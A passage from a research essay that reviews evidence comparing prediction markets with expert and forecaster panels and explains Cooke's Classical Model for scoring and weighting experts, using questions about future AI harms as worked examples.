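| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on traders with better records | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

Improving the formula cut the score by 0.073. The gap between the best formula and the market price was only 0.017, which could be due to chance. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that markets beat polls, and might conclude the reverse from the fourth row alone, even though the traders and their opinions were the same in both.

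A market automatically does some of what the formula does. The last price is recent by definition, and traders who have done well have more to bet with, so comparing a price with a simple average is unfair to the poll. But the poll passed the market only at the step in the third row, which an analyst can't take without a record of the experts' past accuracy. The project had chosen its weights and other settings using data from an earlier year, so the improvement didn't come from fitting the formula to the answers.

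Market prices also seem to leave out some available information. A plain average of the market price and the final poll figure was more accurate than the price alone on 85% of the questions, an advantage too large to be chance. The poll was most useful when the market was thin or the question was a long way from closing. In the project's statistical model, a market with no gap between the best offers to buy and sell was more accurate than the poll only in about the last three months before a question closed. With a gap of 20 points, the market had almost no advantage even in the final days.

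Early in a question's life, the poll's stated probabilities did better than the market's prices mostly because they better distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Reluctance to tie up money for months would explain poorly calibrated prices, but it doesn't explain this difference. The project also checked whether unfilled orders contained useful opinions, and adding those opinions didn't help. The reason for the poll's long-range advantage is therefore unknown. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and there is no good way to extend the pattern to a question open for nine years.

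### Delphi panels and markets in the laboratory

Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*, tested four methods on 227 people, with 11 groups per method. In a nominal group, people write down their estimates alone, discuss them in person, and then estimate again. Participants answered ten factual questions whose answers were percentages.

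No method was significantly more accurate overall. On individual questions, Delphi beat ordinary meetings twice and never lost to them, while markets lost to meetings three times and never won. The traders were the least satisfied with their method and found it the hardest to use. This is weak evidence for Delphi, and the task didn't suit markets because no participant had information that the others lacked. Healy's experiments, in which a Delphi-style poll did better, used more complex information.

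Where information is plentiful and public, the choice of method may hardly matter. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel and colleagues, 2010) covers several thousand sports and film events. For professional American football, the Las Vegas market was only 1% more accurate than a poll of enthusiasts and 3% more accurate than a statistical model with three parameters. But football fans can look up the betting odds, so the poll wasn't fully independent of the market.

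### Analysts with access to secrets

The US intelligence community has run a prediction market on a classified network, using points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe how little the agencies have used it in their reporting, despite evidence that such platforms work. Part of that evidence comes from comparing these platforms with the agencies' ordinary method, in which specialists from several agencies write a report together.

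The researchers drew 99 questions from 41 well-regarded reports and posted them on the market. The reports expressed likelihood in words rather than numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each report seemed to imply. On average, the market's forecasts were 11 percentage points closer to what happened than the analysts' estimates of what the reports implied.

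The market's apparent win is less clear because the readers may have let their own opinions affect how they interpreted the reports. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) relays this objection from Mandel, to which the study's researchers, Lehner and Stastny, replied. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their personal forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they attributed to the reports. Five readers is a small sample, but such a high correlation suggests that the study was measuring the readers at least as much as the reports.

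The readers' own forecasts, made before they opened the reports, were about as accurate as the market's. Their mean squared error was 0.194, and it rose to 0.252 when they estimated what the reports implied. On 22 of the 83 questions where at least two people interpreted a report, their figures differed by 50 points or more. The market also had advantages unrelated to trading, because its participants could choose their topics and update when they liked, while analysts usually answer the questions policymakers ask.

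The study is therefore poor evidence that markets beat experts. It better supports the claim that a written report without probabilities leaves out much of what its authors know. Any structured elicitation would have required them to state probabilities.

### The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30%

Many accounts of forecasting include the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with classified information. The claim became public through a leak to a Washington Post columnist. Penn Today repeated it as a finding about superforecasters, and Atanasov and colleagues also write that elite forecasters were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

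IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) traces the figure to an unpublished study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the intelligence community's market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions and found a 35% difference. That is the gap between the market and the most accurate of about twenty formulas for combining the project's forecasts. The formula included the project's usual weighting and adjustments, which were not applied to the market's forecasts.

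Comparing the project's own market with the intelligence market is fairer, and it reduces the amateurs' advantage to about 10%, which could be chance. When their forecasts were simply averaged, the project's forecasters did notably worse than the intelligence market. Goldstein and colleagues addressed one concern about choosing the winning formula afterwards by pointing out that several of their other formulas came within 2% of it. But that is evidence for sophisticated formulas in general, not evidence that amateurs are better forecasters.

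A representative of Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study didn't test a pool made up only of superforecasters either. The winning formula combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters.

The corrections in IFP's article and in the forum post by technicalities and colleagues aren't independent, because the consultancy Arb produced both. One of Arb's two heads also helps lead the forecasting group Samotsvety, so Arb had no obvious reason to play down forecasters' abilities.

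Secret information may still be useful. The intelligence market's traders weren't necessarily specialists in what they traded on, and one commenter on the forum post notes that an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the rouble. IFP also gives a case in which the agencies were well ahead. US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high", while the Metaculus crowd stayed below 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv, forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. One case can't establish a general advantage, but an AI company's unpublished test results are more like intelligence about troop movements than like the information relevant to most tournament questions.

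The best comparison of specialist and generalist forecasters in IFP's review covers 217 questions about infectious disease. Experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average of the experts, and experts with forecasting experience did best. Hypermind, which runs prediction markets, presented these results. The experts had all volunteered to forecast, so they were probably better at it than their colleagues. Panel organisers choosing between the two groups would do well to look for people who belong to both.

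### Superforecasters against real-money markets

Most of the markets above used play money or points. Good Judgment Inc has since compared its professional superforecasters with Polymarket's real-money prices. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* covers 25 interest-rate meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. Each forecast gave probabilities for a rise, a cut or no change.

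The superforecasters had the better Brier score on 76% of the 1,756 days on which both sources had a forecast. Averaged by meeting, they scored 0.102 and Polymarket scored 0.126. Karvetski works for Good Judgment Inc, which sells the superforecasters' predictions, so the company chose and scored a comparison that included its own product. The scoring looks fair because it includes every meeting and day for which both sources had forecasts.

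The 1,756 days provide at most 25 independent results, because forecasts for the same meeting barely change from day to day and all depend on one decision. Central banks often move in the same direction, which lowers the effective number further. The study gives no margin of error. Economists also publish interest rate forecasts constantly, and traders in other markets reveal their expectations every day, so both sides had far more information than anyone has about an AI disaster.

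The financial writer Aaron Brown reanalysed the data in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished. He found that buying every contract the superforecasters thought underpriced and selling every one they thought overpriced would have made $477 on 6,393 one-dollar bets. He also found that a mixture of 60% superforecasters and 40% Polymarket beat either alone. Brown chose those weights using the same data, which weakens the result, because the best mixture can never do worse than either source alone on the data used to choose it. The result does agree with the Good Judgment Project's finding that an equally weighted average of prices and stated probabilities improves accuracy.

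Both sources were poorly calibrated at the extremes. Events with a forecast below 20% from either source almost never happened. These results come from interest-rate decisions, so they don't show whether the same is true of 5% or 10% forecasts of a disaster.

Brown also describes *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a paper published by the Federal Reserve that compares Kalshi's prices with forecasts by financial professionals. The prices were about as accurate as the New York Fed's survey of market expectations and Bloomberg's consensus of forecasters, and they beat the consensus on consumer-price inflation. The Federal Reserve doesn't sell forecasts, so this study is the more disinterested of the two. However, the professionals answered surveys, and nobody had them discuss their reasoning or weighted their answers by their track records.

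Market companies also publish accuracy figures. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 of Hypermind's own markets over twelve years. It compares them with other markets, so it can support Hypermind's claim to be a good market but doesn't show whether a panel would have been better.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing a market with a panel weighted by Cooke's method on the same questions. The nearest substitutes are repliCATS, which used a structured protocol but combined judgments with other formulas, and the Good Judgment Project's polls, which weighted people by past accuracy but didn't use Cooke's scores or a panel of specialists. The claim that a Cooke-weighted panel would beat a market therefore has to rest on separate evidence about how well the weighting works and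 how markets compare with other ways of combining opinions.

Nearly all the dated questions in the table below resolved within about a year. "Tie" means the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

| Comparison | Question type | Horizon | Sample size | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repliCATS panels and Replication Markets (Mody and colleagues) | Replication of social science papers | No fixed date | 37 papers | Tie |
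| IDEA panels and a market | Replication of COVID-19 preprints | Months | 29 claims | Tie, market slightly ahead |
| Team polls and a double auction (*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*) | Geopolitics | Mostly months | 261 events | Polls with weighting, but market over a simple average |
| Team polls and an automated market maker (Atanasov and colleagues) | Geopolitics | Mostly one to five months | 136 questions | Tie |
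| Stated probabilities and prices from the same traders | Geopolitics | 102 days on average | 113 questions | Tie, average of both better than prices |
| Delphi and a market (Graefe and Armstrong) | Facts | None | 10 questions, 11 groups per method | Tie |
| Intelligence market and analysts' reports | Geopolitics | Several months to a year | 99 questions | Market, but only against readers' interpretations |
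| Good Judgment Project market and intelligence market | Geopolitics | Mostly months | 139 questions | Tie |
| Superforecasters and Polymarket (Karvetski) | Interest-rate decisions | Weeks to months | 25 meetings | Superforecasters, margin of error not given |

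## Scoring and weighting experts with Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed his method at Delft University of Technology and set it out in full in 1991. It weights experts by their answers to questions the analyst can check. It is also called the Classical Model, after classical statistics, because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and compares that hypothesis with data. *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview with Cooke, traces the first applications to ESTEC, the European Space Agency's technical centre. In the 1990s, US and European nuclear authorities used the method to estimate the consequences of reactor accidents, including the spread of radioactive material and its effects on health. *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, by Cooke and Goossens, examines 45 panels, all under contract to clients who reviewed and approved the results. Later panels have covered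 volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and invasive fish.

Most of these panels estimated quantities, such as metres of sea-level rise, and the standard method works only for quantities. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, say that Cooke also proposed a version for events that either happen or don't, but that it has rarely been used and needs many more calibration questions. A panel on the 2035 disaster question would therefore normally estimate how many people the deadliest AI-driven event will kill by then. The analyst would read the chance of at least 50 deaths off the resulting distribution, and would need a separate question for the damage in dollars.

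### Three percentiles per question

For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, to which the expert assigns probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, from lowest to highest.

Experts do this for the questions the client wants answered, called the questions of interest, and for a set of calibration questions from the same field. Hanea and Nane give the example of a panel that meets in November 2019 to estimate what percentage of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. The percentages for 2015 to 2018 could serve as calibration questions if the official report with those figures comes out in December. The experts' ranges should contain the answers about as often as the experts claim, though they aren't expected to know the answers exactly.

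Three percentiles don't specify a whole distribution, so the analyst also needs a lowest and a highest possible value, which are the ends of the background range. To get this range, the analyst takes the interval from the lowest 5th percentile any expert gave to the highest 95th percentile, stretches it to include the true answer if that is known, and extends it by 10% of its length at each end. For percentages, the range can be 0 to 100 instead. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals between adjacent values. If the experts' answers differ by a factor of more than about 10,000, the analyst does all this on a logarithmic scale.

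This step can exclude the worst outcomes, which matter most in a study of catastrophes. Suppose a panel estimates deaths from an AI disaster, and the experts' lowest 5th percentile is 1 and their highest 95th percentile is 1,000. The background range stops at about 1,100, or about 2,000 on a logarithmic scale, and the final distribution gives no chance to a higher toll. But an expert who put the 95th percentile at 1,000 left a 5% chance of more deaths than that, and may have been thinking of millions. Hanea and Nane see no theoretical or practical problem with using other percentiles, so the analyst could also ask for the 99th.

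### Statistical accuracy

If an expert's percentiles are right, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. Call these expected shares *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and call the observed shares over *N* calibration questions *s*. The analyst calculates

T = 2N × the sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s/p)

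where an empty range adds nothing. T is zero if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and grows as they move apart. The expert's score is then

statistical accuracy = the chance that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T

For an expert whose percentiles were right, the chi-square distribution describes how T would vary by chance over many independent questions. Statistical accuracy is a p-value, the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly as the one being scored. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score near 0 means that bad luck is an implausible explanation for the expert's poor result.

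In this example, two experts each answer ten calibration questions. Expert A's ranges are about right, while expert B is overconfident and gives ranges that are too narrow. The "term" columns show what each range adds to T.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | A's count | A's term | B's count | B's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 5% | 1 | 1.386 | 3 | 10.751 |
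| 5th percentile to median | 45% | 4 | −0.942 | 2 | −3.244 |
| Median to 95th percentile | 45% | 5 | 1.054 | 2 | −3.244 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 5% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10.751 |
| Total | 100% | 10 | 1.498 | 10 | 15.014 |

The two experts' scores are the probabilities that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 1.498 and 15.014, which are 0.683 and 0.0018 respectively. Hanea and Nane use B's pattern as an example of poor calibration and put its score at around 0.01, but the formula gives 0.0018. B's ranges missed the true answer on six of the ten questions. An expert with well-calibrated 90% ranges would miss six or more about once in 6,800 sets of ten questions.

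The score falls very quickly as the number of misses grows. The next table assumes ten questions, with the misses split evenly between too high and too low and the other answers split evenly around the median.

| Answers outside the 90% range | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.0018 |
| 8 | 0.000005 |

The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because ten answers can't split into 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. An expert who misses none scores lower than one who misses two, since ranges that always contain the answer are probably too wide. The score also falls if an expert is consistently too high or too low. An expert would score only 0.001 if all ten answers lay between the 5th percentile and the median, even though none were missed.

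### The information score

An expert could avoid misses by giving huge ranges, which would be useless to the client. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is, compared with one spread evenly over the background range. For one question,

information = the sum over the four ranges of p × ln(p/r)

where *r* is the fraction of the background range that each of the expert's ranges takes up. The expert's overall score is the average over the calibration questions. Someone whose distribution is perfectly flat scores 0.

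On a question about a percentage, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Hanea and Nane point out that the score depends on more than the width of the 90% range. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, even though that range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

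An expert's information score doesn't depend on whether the expert is right, but it depends on the other experts' answers. An extreme answer from one expert widens the background range and raises everyone else's information scores. Information scores from two studies therefore can't be compared exactly. Statistical accuracy doesn't depend on the other experts' answers, but comparing it fairly across studies requires an adjustment if they used different numbers of questions.

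### From scores to weights

The analyst multiplies the two scores and gives zero weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off, α:

unscaled weight = statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy is at least α, and otherwise 0

Dividing each expert's result by the panel's total makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose A has an information score of 1 and B, whose ranges are narrower, has a score of 2. With no cut-off,

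A = 0.683 × 1 = 0.683

B = 0.0018 × 2 = 0.0036

A's share = 0.683 / (0.683 + 0.0036) = 99.5%

B is twice as informative but gets only 0.5% of the weight, because A's statistical accuracy is 378 times as high. To match A's weight, B would need an information score of 378. Halving the width of B's ranges on every question would add only about 0.6 to the score, and more of the ranges would probably miss the true value.

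Cooke designed the scores to work this way. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016), he calls statistical accuracy a "fast" function and information a "slow" one. Accuracy therefore largely determines an expert's weight, and information mainly separates experts who are about equally accurate. Real panels show the same contrast. Hanea and Nane report that information scores ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81 among 322 experts in older studies. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared the best and worst experts in each of 33 later panels and found that the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst's. This ratio shouldn't be taken literally, because the chi-square approximation is unreliable for very small probabilities, but the gap is clearly much wider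 than any gap in information.

The calculation above uses global weights, which are the same for every question because they are based on an expert's average information score. Item weights instead use the expert's information score on each question. Suppose two experts are equally accurate and have the same average information score. Global weights give each of them 50% on every question. On a question where one has an information score of 1.5 and the other 0.5, item weights give them 75% and 25%. Experts can therefore reduce their own influence where they know less by giving wider ranges. This helps only if they can tell where they know less, and Cooke has only anecdotal evidence that training improves that ability. Colson and Cooke report that item weights are more common in practice.

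### Averaging the distributions

The analyst combines the experts with a linear pool, which is a weighted average of their probabilities:

pooled probability of an outcome = the sum over experts of weight × that expert's probability

Suppose the question of interest is what percentage of power companies will let AI systems run their grids without human approval in 2035. A answers 18, 30 and 42, and B answers 81, 85 and 89. With a background range of 0 to 100, these answers have information scores of 1 and 2, so global and item weights are the same.

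| Combination | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance that more than half will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 18 | 30 | 42 | 4% |
| B alone | 81 | 85 | 89 | 97% |
| Linear pool, Cooke's weights | 18 | 30 | 48 | 5% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 19 | 58 | 89 | 51% |
| Average of the two experts' percentiles | 49.5 | 57.5 | 65.5 | 92% |

Although B has only 0.5% of the weight, including B raises the pool's 95th percentile from 42 to 48. An expert with almost no influence on the median can still noticeably shift the extremes. The chance that more than half of companies will do this rises only from 4.3% to 4.8%.

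The last row shows the common mistake of averaging the experts' percentiles. The result puts 90% of the probability between 49.5 and 65.5, a range to which A and B each give only about 1%. A linear pool with equal weights produces a wide distribution with a peak at each expert's answer, which at least shows that the two disagree. Colson and Cooke report that averaging percentiles with equal weights produced a combined forecast with a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 panels, and below 0.001 in nine of those.

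### Where to set the cut-off

The theory behind the weights requires a cut-off, an accuracy score below which an expert gets no weight, but doesn't specify its value. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) credits the statistician Simon French with the usual solution, which is to choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. The analyst starts with every expert in the pool and drops the least accurate, one at a time, until only the most accurate is left. At each step, the analyst scores the pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. The version with the highest product of accuracy and information becomes the panel's answer.

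This procedure can leave very few experts with any weight. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives the scores of 11 fisheries experts, most of whom answered 15 calibration questions about fish in the Great Lakes region. Nine of them had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, which is good for such studies, but the optimised cut-off gave all the weight to Expert 4.

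| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight with no cut-off | Weight with optimised cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 19% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 19% | 0% |
| 9 | 0.53 | 1.29 | 0.68 | 20% | 0% |
| Other eight | 0.000002 to 0.67 | 0.61 to 1.47 | 0.000003 to 0.56 | 42% | 0% |

Experts 8 and 9 had higher products than Expert 4 but got no weight, because the cut-off depends only on accuracy. With so few questions, the difference between 0.53 and 0.76 could easily be luck.

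Cooke argues that experts with zero weight haven't been rejected, because the remaining experts already capture what they know. Their percentiles also still help set the background range. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on ice sheets in which one expert had zero weight, but removing that person entirely lowered the pool's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. These are fair points about the calibration questions, but on the questions of interest, the ten carp experts could affect the result only through the ends of the range. The calibration scores can't show whether they knew something about those questions that Expert 4 didn't.

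Optimising the cut-off doesn't always find the best combination either. In a defence study that Hanea and Nane describe, three experts tied at 0.928, the highest possible accuracy on 13 questions, so no cut-off could separate them. The pool of all three did worse than any of them alone. Removing one particular expert from the panel raised the pool's accuracy to 0.928.

Some practitioners avoid the problem by keeping every expert. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these panels, sets the cut-off low enough that everyone gets some weight. Cooke says this isn't really consistent with the theory but has worked well in practice. Simulations by Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, support Aspinall's choice. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 calibration questions each and scored the combined forecasts on new questions.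 Optimised weighting gave almost all the weight to one or two experts, and its error ranged from 6% lower to 1% higher than that of equal weighting. Weighting with no cut-off had 13% to 19% less error than equal weighting. Simulated experts may behave more regularly than real ones, but an analyst should at least report the result with no cut-off alongside the optimised one.

### What the score rewards

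A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. The Brier score has this property for each forecast separately. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, argue that it therefore rewards honesty but not necessarily quality. They imagine two forecasters who each give 1,000 daily forecasts of rain, with 100 forecasts at 5%, 100 at 15% and so on up to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days with a forecast above 50%. On the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better, the perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0.34 and the other scores 0.18.

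Nane and Cooke see this as a flaw in the Brier score, but many people would prefer the second forecaster, who is badly underconfident yet almost always on the right side of 50%. That forecaster's AUC is 0.99, compared with 0.83 for the calibrated one. If a track record shows the underconfidence, an analyst can correct it by pushing the forecasts toward 0% and 100%, as the Good Judgment Project did with its averages. Cooke's method suits a client who must take the stated probabilities at face value, which is more common without a long track record for correcting them.

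Statistical accuracy scores a whole set of answers at once, so its guarantee of honesty is weaker. Cooke's proof assumes that the questions are independent and that the expert's probabilities for the four ranges are the same on every question. With enough questions, the expert then gets the highest expected score only by giving ranges that they believe have 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% chances of containing the true answer. The information score doesn't change this result as long as it stays within fixed limits. The proof doesn't show that ten questions are enough. It also covers only weights with a cut-off, and Colson and Cooke acknowledge that the version without optimisation doesn't meet its conditions.

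The guarantee concerns the averages over all the questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question, and the formulas show that they don't always. Suppose there are 20 calibration questions about percentages, and an expert knows only that every answer is between 1% and 99%. The expert could answer as follows:

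| Number of questions | Percentiles given | Where the true answer must fall |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1, 99.8, 99.9 | 5th percentile to median |
| 9 | 0.1, 0.2, 99.9 | Median to 95th percentile |
| 1 | 99.7, 99.8, 99.9 | Below the 5th percentile |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | Above the 95th percentile |

The observed shares are exactly 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, so this expert has a perfect statistical accuracy of 1. The information score is about 3.1, because the expert puts a lot of probability on a tiny part of the scale in every answer. The product of the two scores is more than four times A's 0.683, even though the expert knows almost nothing.

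An analyst who read these answers would throw them out, but milder versions would be harder to spot. With ten questions, an expert who is sure that every true value is inside their 90% range, with five above their medians and five below, can expect a score of 0.55. Deliberately setting one range too low and another too high would raise the score to 0.83.

An expert with a stake in the result could also answer the calibration questions honestly, earn a high weight, and then slant the questions of interest. Scoring does not prevent this if the expert can tell which questions are which. Calibration questions about past events are easy to recognise. Hanea and Nane suggest that calibration questions about the near future may not stand out when the analyst mixes them with the questions of interest.

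### How many calibration questions are enough

The default number of calibration questions is ten. Of the 49 studies that Nane and Cooke analysed, 21 used exactly ten, and the others used between 7 and 21. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when a panel has up to 35 questions of interest and a day or more for its workshop.

Ten questions can't reliably separate a good expert from a mediocre one. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer 90% of the time has a 7% chance of missing three or more out of ten, while one whose ranges contain it only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing two or fewer. More questions help. In Calleo's simulations with 30 independent questions, experts whose ranges were about two thirds of the proper width scored below 0.05 in 65% of cases, and those whose ranges were half the proper width did so in 96%.

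Even a few questions are useful because experts differ so much. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of the 322 experts in the older studies had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. With ten questions, an analyst can usually identify the experts whose ranges are far too narrow, and removing or down-weighting them may provide most of the benefit.

Small differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give the same 90% ranges on ten questions and differ only in four medians. One expert's four medians are exactly right. The formula counts a true answer equal to the median as falling below it, so the true answers split 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score is 0.39. The other expert's four medians are wrong, but the true answers split 1, 4, 4 and 1, and the score is 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated and that the gap should not be given much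 importance. But the weights depend on these scores, so if the two have equal information scores and there is no cut-off, the expert with the worse medians gets 68% of the weight.

The pool's score is also unstable. Cooke says that dropping one of ten calibration questions often changes the pool's statistical accuracy by a factor of two or three. Readers of a panel's report should check whether the answers to the questions of interest also change much.

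Adding questions helps less if the answers are related. The chi-square formula assumes the answers are independent, but a single surprise can push many of them in the same direction. Calleo simulated experts whose percentiles were right and counted how many scored below 0.05, which should happen about 5% of the time. With independent questions, 3% scored below 0.05 on ten questions and 6% on a hundred. When the answers were strongly related, 14% did on ten questions and 68% on a hundred. In three real panels on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A set of questions about AI progress in the same year could have this problem, because unexpectedly fast progress would affect many of the answers at once.

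Related questions distort experts' scores more than their weights. Calleo's corrected scores measured experts' calibration better, but weights based on them predicted new answers no better than the ordinary weights, and sometimes slightly worse. A surprise shared by related questions lowers every expert's score, so the better experts can still score higher than the others.

Weighting also can't fix a panel in which everyone is badly calibrated. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts with complete answers had a statistical accuracy below 0.001, but the optimised weights still gave one of them 98% of the total. The weights are relative, so a badly calibrated expert can dominate if the others score worse. Hanea and Nane say that experience since 1991 favours equal weights in such cases over adjusting the scoring to spread the weight. Readers need the experts' scores as well as the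 weights, because the weights alone would hide the problem.

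## Testing whether performance weighting works on new questions

Cooke's performance weighting is worth the effort only if experts who do well on the calibration questions also do well on the questions of interest. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in past panels' records.

### The Delft database

Cooke and Goossens published the records of the first 45 panels in 2008. The panels included 521 experts, of whom 231 worked on volcanoes and dams and 98 on nuclear safety. The rest worked on subjects such as chemical plants, space debris, water pollution, food poisoning and banking. Each panel had 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 calibration questions.

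Later panels had better funding and more uniform designs, so most recent research uses them. Colson and Cooke collected 33 panels commissioned between 2006 and March 2015 by clients such as the British government and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions in total.

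None of the 49 panels is about AI. Most cover health, natural hazards or the environment, though a few dealt with terrorism, political violence, geopolitics and food prices after Brexit (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*). The closest to AI in either collection is an older panel of 13 information security experts, who answered ten calibration questions. On that panel, equal weighting had slightly better statistical accuracy (0.80 versus 0.71), but performance weighting had a much higher information score (1.72 versus 1.01).

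Most experts in the newer panels were badly calibrated. In the 2019 count, only 133 of 516 (26%) had a statistical accuracy of at least 0.05, although most panels had one or two members who reached that level. If those members reliably do better than their colleagues, an equal average gives their judgments too little weight.

### Scores on the questions that set the weights

Performance weighting looks excellent when analysts score it on the same questions they used to set the weights. It beat equal weighting in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels. Its combined score, the product of statistical accuracy and information, was typically 3.36 times that of equal weighting. Even when each panel's best expert got all the weight, the score was typically 1.84 times that of equal weighting.

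These in-sample results are weak evidence, because the analyst tries several cut-offs and keeps the one that scores best on the same questions. Equal weighting isn't one of the options, so performance weighting can still score worse, but the comparison strongly favours it. Suppose eight experts are all perfectly calibrated and answer many questions independently. Their statistical accuracy scores will be spread evenly between 0 and 1 by chance, and the highest of the eight will average 0.89. On new questions, that expert's score will average only 0.5.

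### Holding back some of the questions

The ideal test is to wait for the answers to the questions of interest, although clients usually consult experts because those answers won't arrive in time. In one early study, the answers arrived a year later. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts predicted 16 published rent indices for Dutch offices, which served as calibration questions, and 15 rents on an investment firm's own properties. In a 2008 reply to critics, Cooke used each half of this panel's questions to predict the other half, and the halves appear to match the indices and the firm's rents. On the firm's rents, performance weighting had a statistical accuracy of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for equal weighting, and performance weighting's information score was four times as high. These results come from one panel with a one-year horizon.

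For other panels, researchers use cross-validation, which treats some of the calibration questions as if they were new. With ten questions, Colson and Cooke's version works as follows:

1. Set aside two of the ten questions.
2. Calculate the experts' weights, including the cut-off, from the other eight.
3. Combine the experts' answers to the two held-back questions, once with those weights and once with equal weights.
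4. Score both combinations on the two true answers.
5. Repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing two questions, and average each method's scores.
6. Divide the average for performance weighting by the average for equal weighting.

A result above 1 means performance weighting did better. Colson and Cooke trained on 80% of the questions because weights based on fewer questions were unstable and less like the weights a client would receive.

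Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 panels. If the methods were equally good and the panels independent, it would win that many about one time in 1,000. Its combined score was typically 1.44 times that of equal weighting, so most of the in-sample advantage disappeared. In the extended collection it won in 42 of 49 panels, and the typical ratio was 1.63. Unless Cooke and his colleagues revised some earlier results, it must have won in all 16 added panels.

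The 33 panels aren't as independent as the calculation assumes. According to Cooke's supplement to the 2017 paper, one research centre ran eight of them for one foundation, all on the effectiveness of grants for children's health insurance, tobacco control or childhood obesity. Performance weighting won all eight. Without them, its record is 18 out of 25, and a record at least that good would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

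### Narrower ranges at some cost in accuracy

Performance weighting won on the combined score only because its distributions were much more concentrated, which raised its information score. In the 49 panels, its average statistical accuracy on held-back questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. In Colson and Cooke's panels, its information score was about twice that of equal weighting, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide.

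Cooke and colleagues conclude that the method adds information without sacrificing accuracy, but the drop from 0.54 to 0.43 is larger than it looks. On a two-question test, a forecast would score about 0.54 on average if its 90% ranges contained the true answer 88% of the time, and 0.43 if they did so only 74% of the time. These conversions are rough because they assume that misses are independent and fall equally above and below the range, and because some panels had more than two test questions. Still, the probability of a rare disaster depends on the ends of the distribution, where ranges that are too narrow do the most harm.

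A test with two questions also penalizes overconfidence too little. The next table shows the average statistical accuracy of three imaginary forecasters. The five-question figures come from simulations in Cooke (2013), *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, and the two-question figures follow from the scoring formula.

| How often the 90% ranges contain the true answer | Average on two questions | Average on five questions |
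|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.23 |

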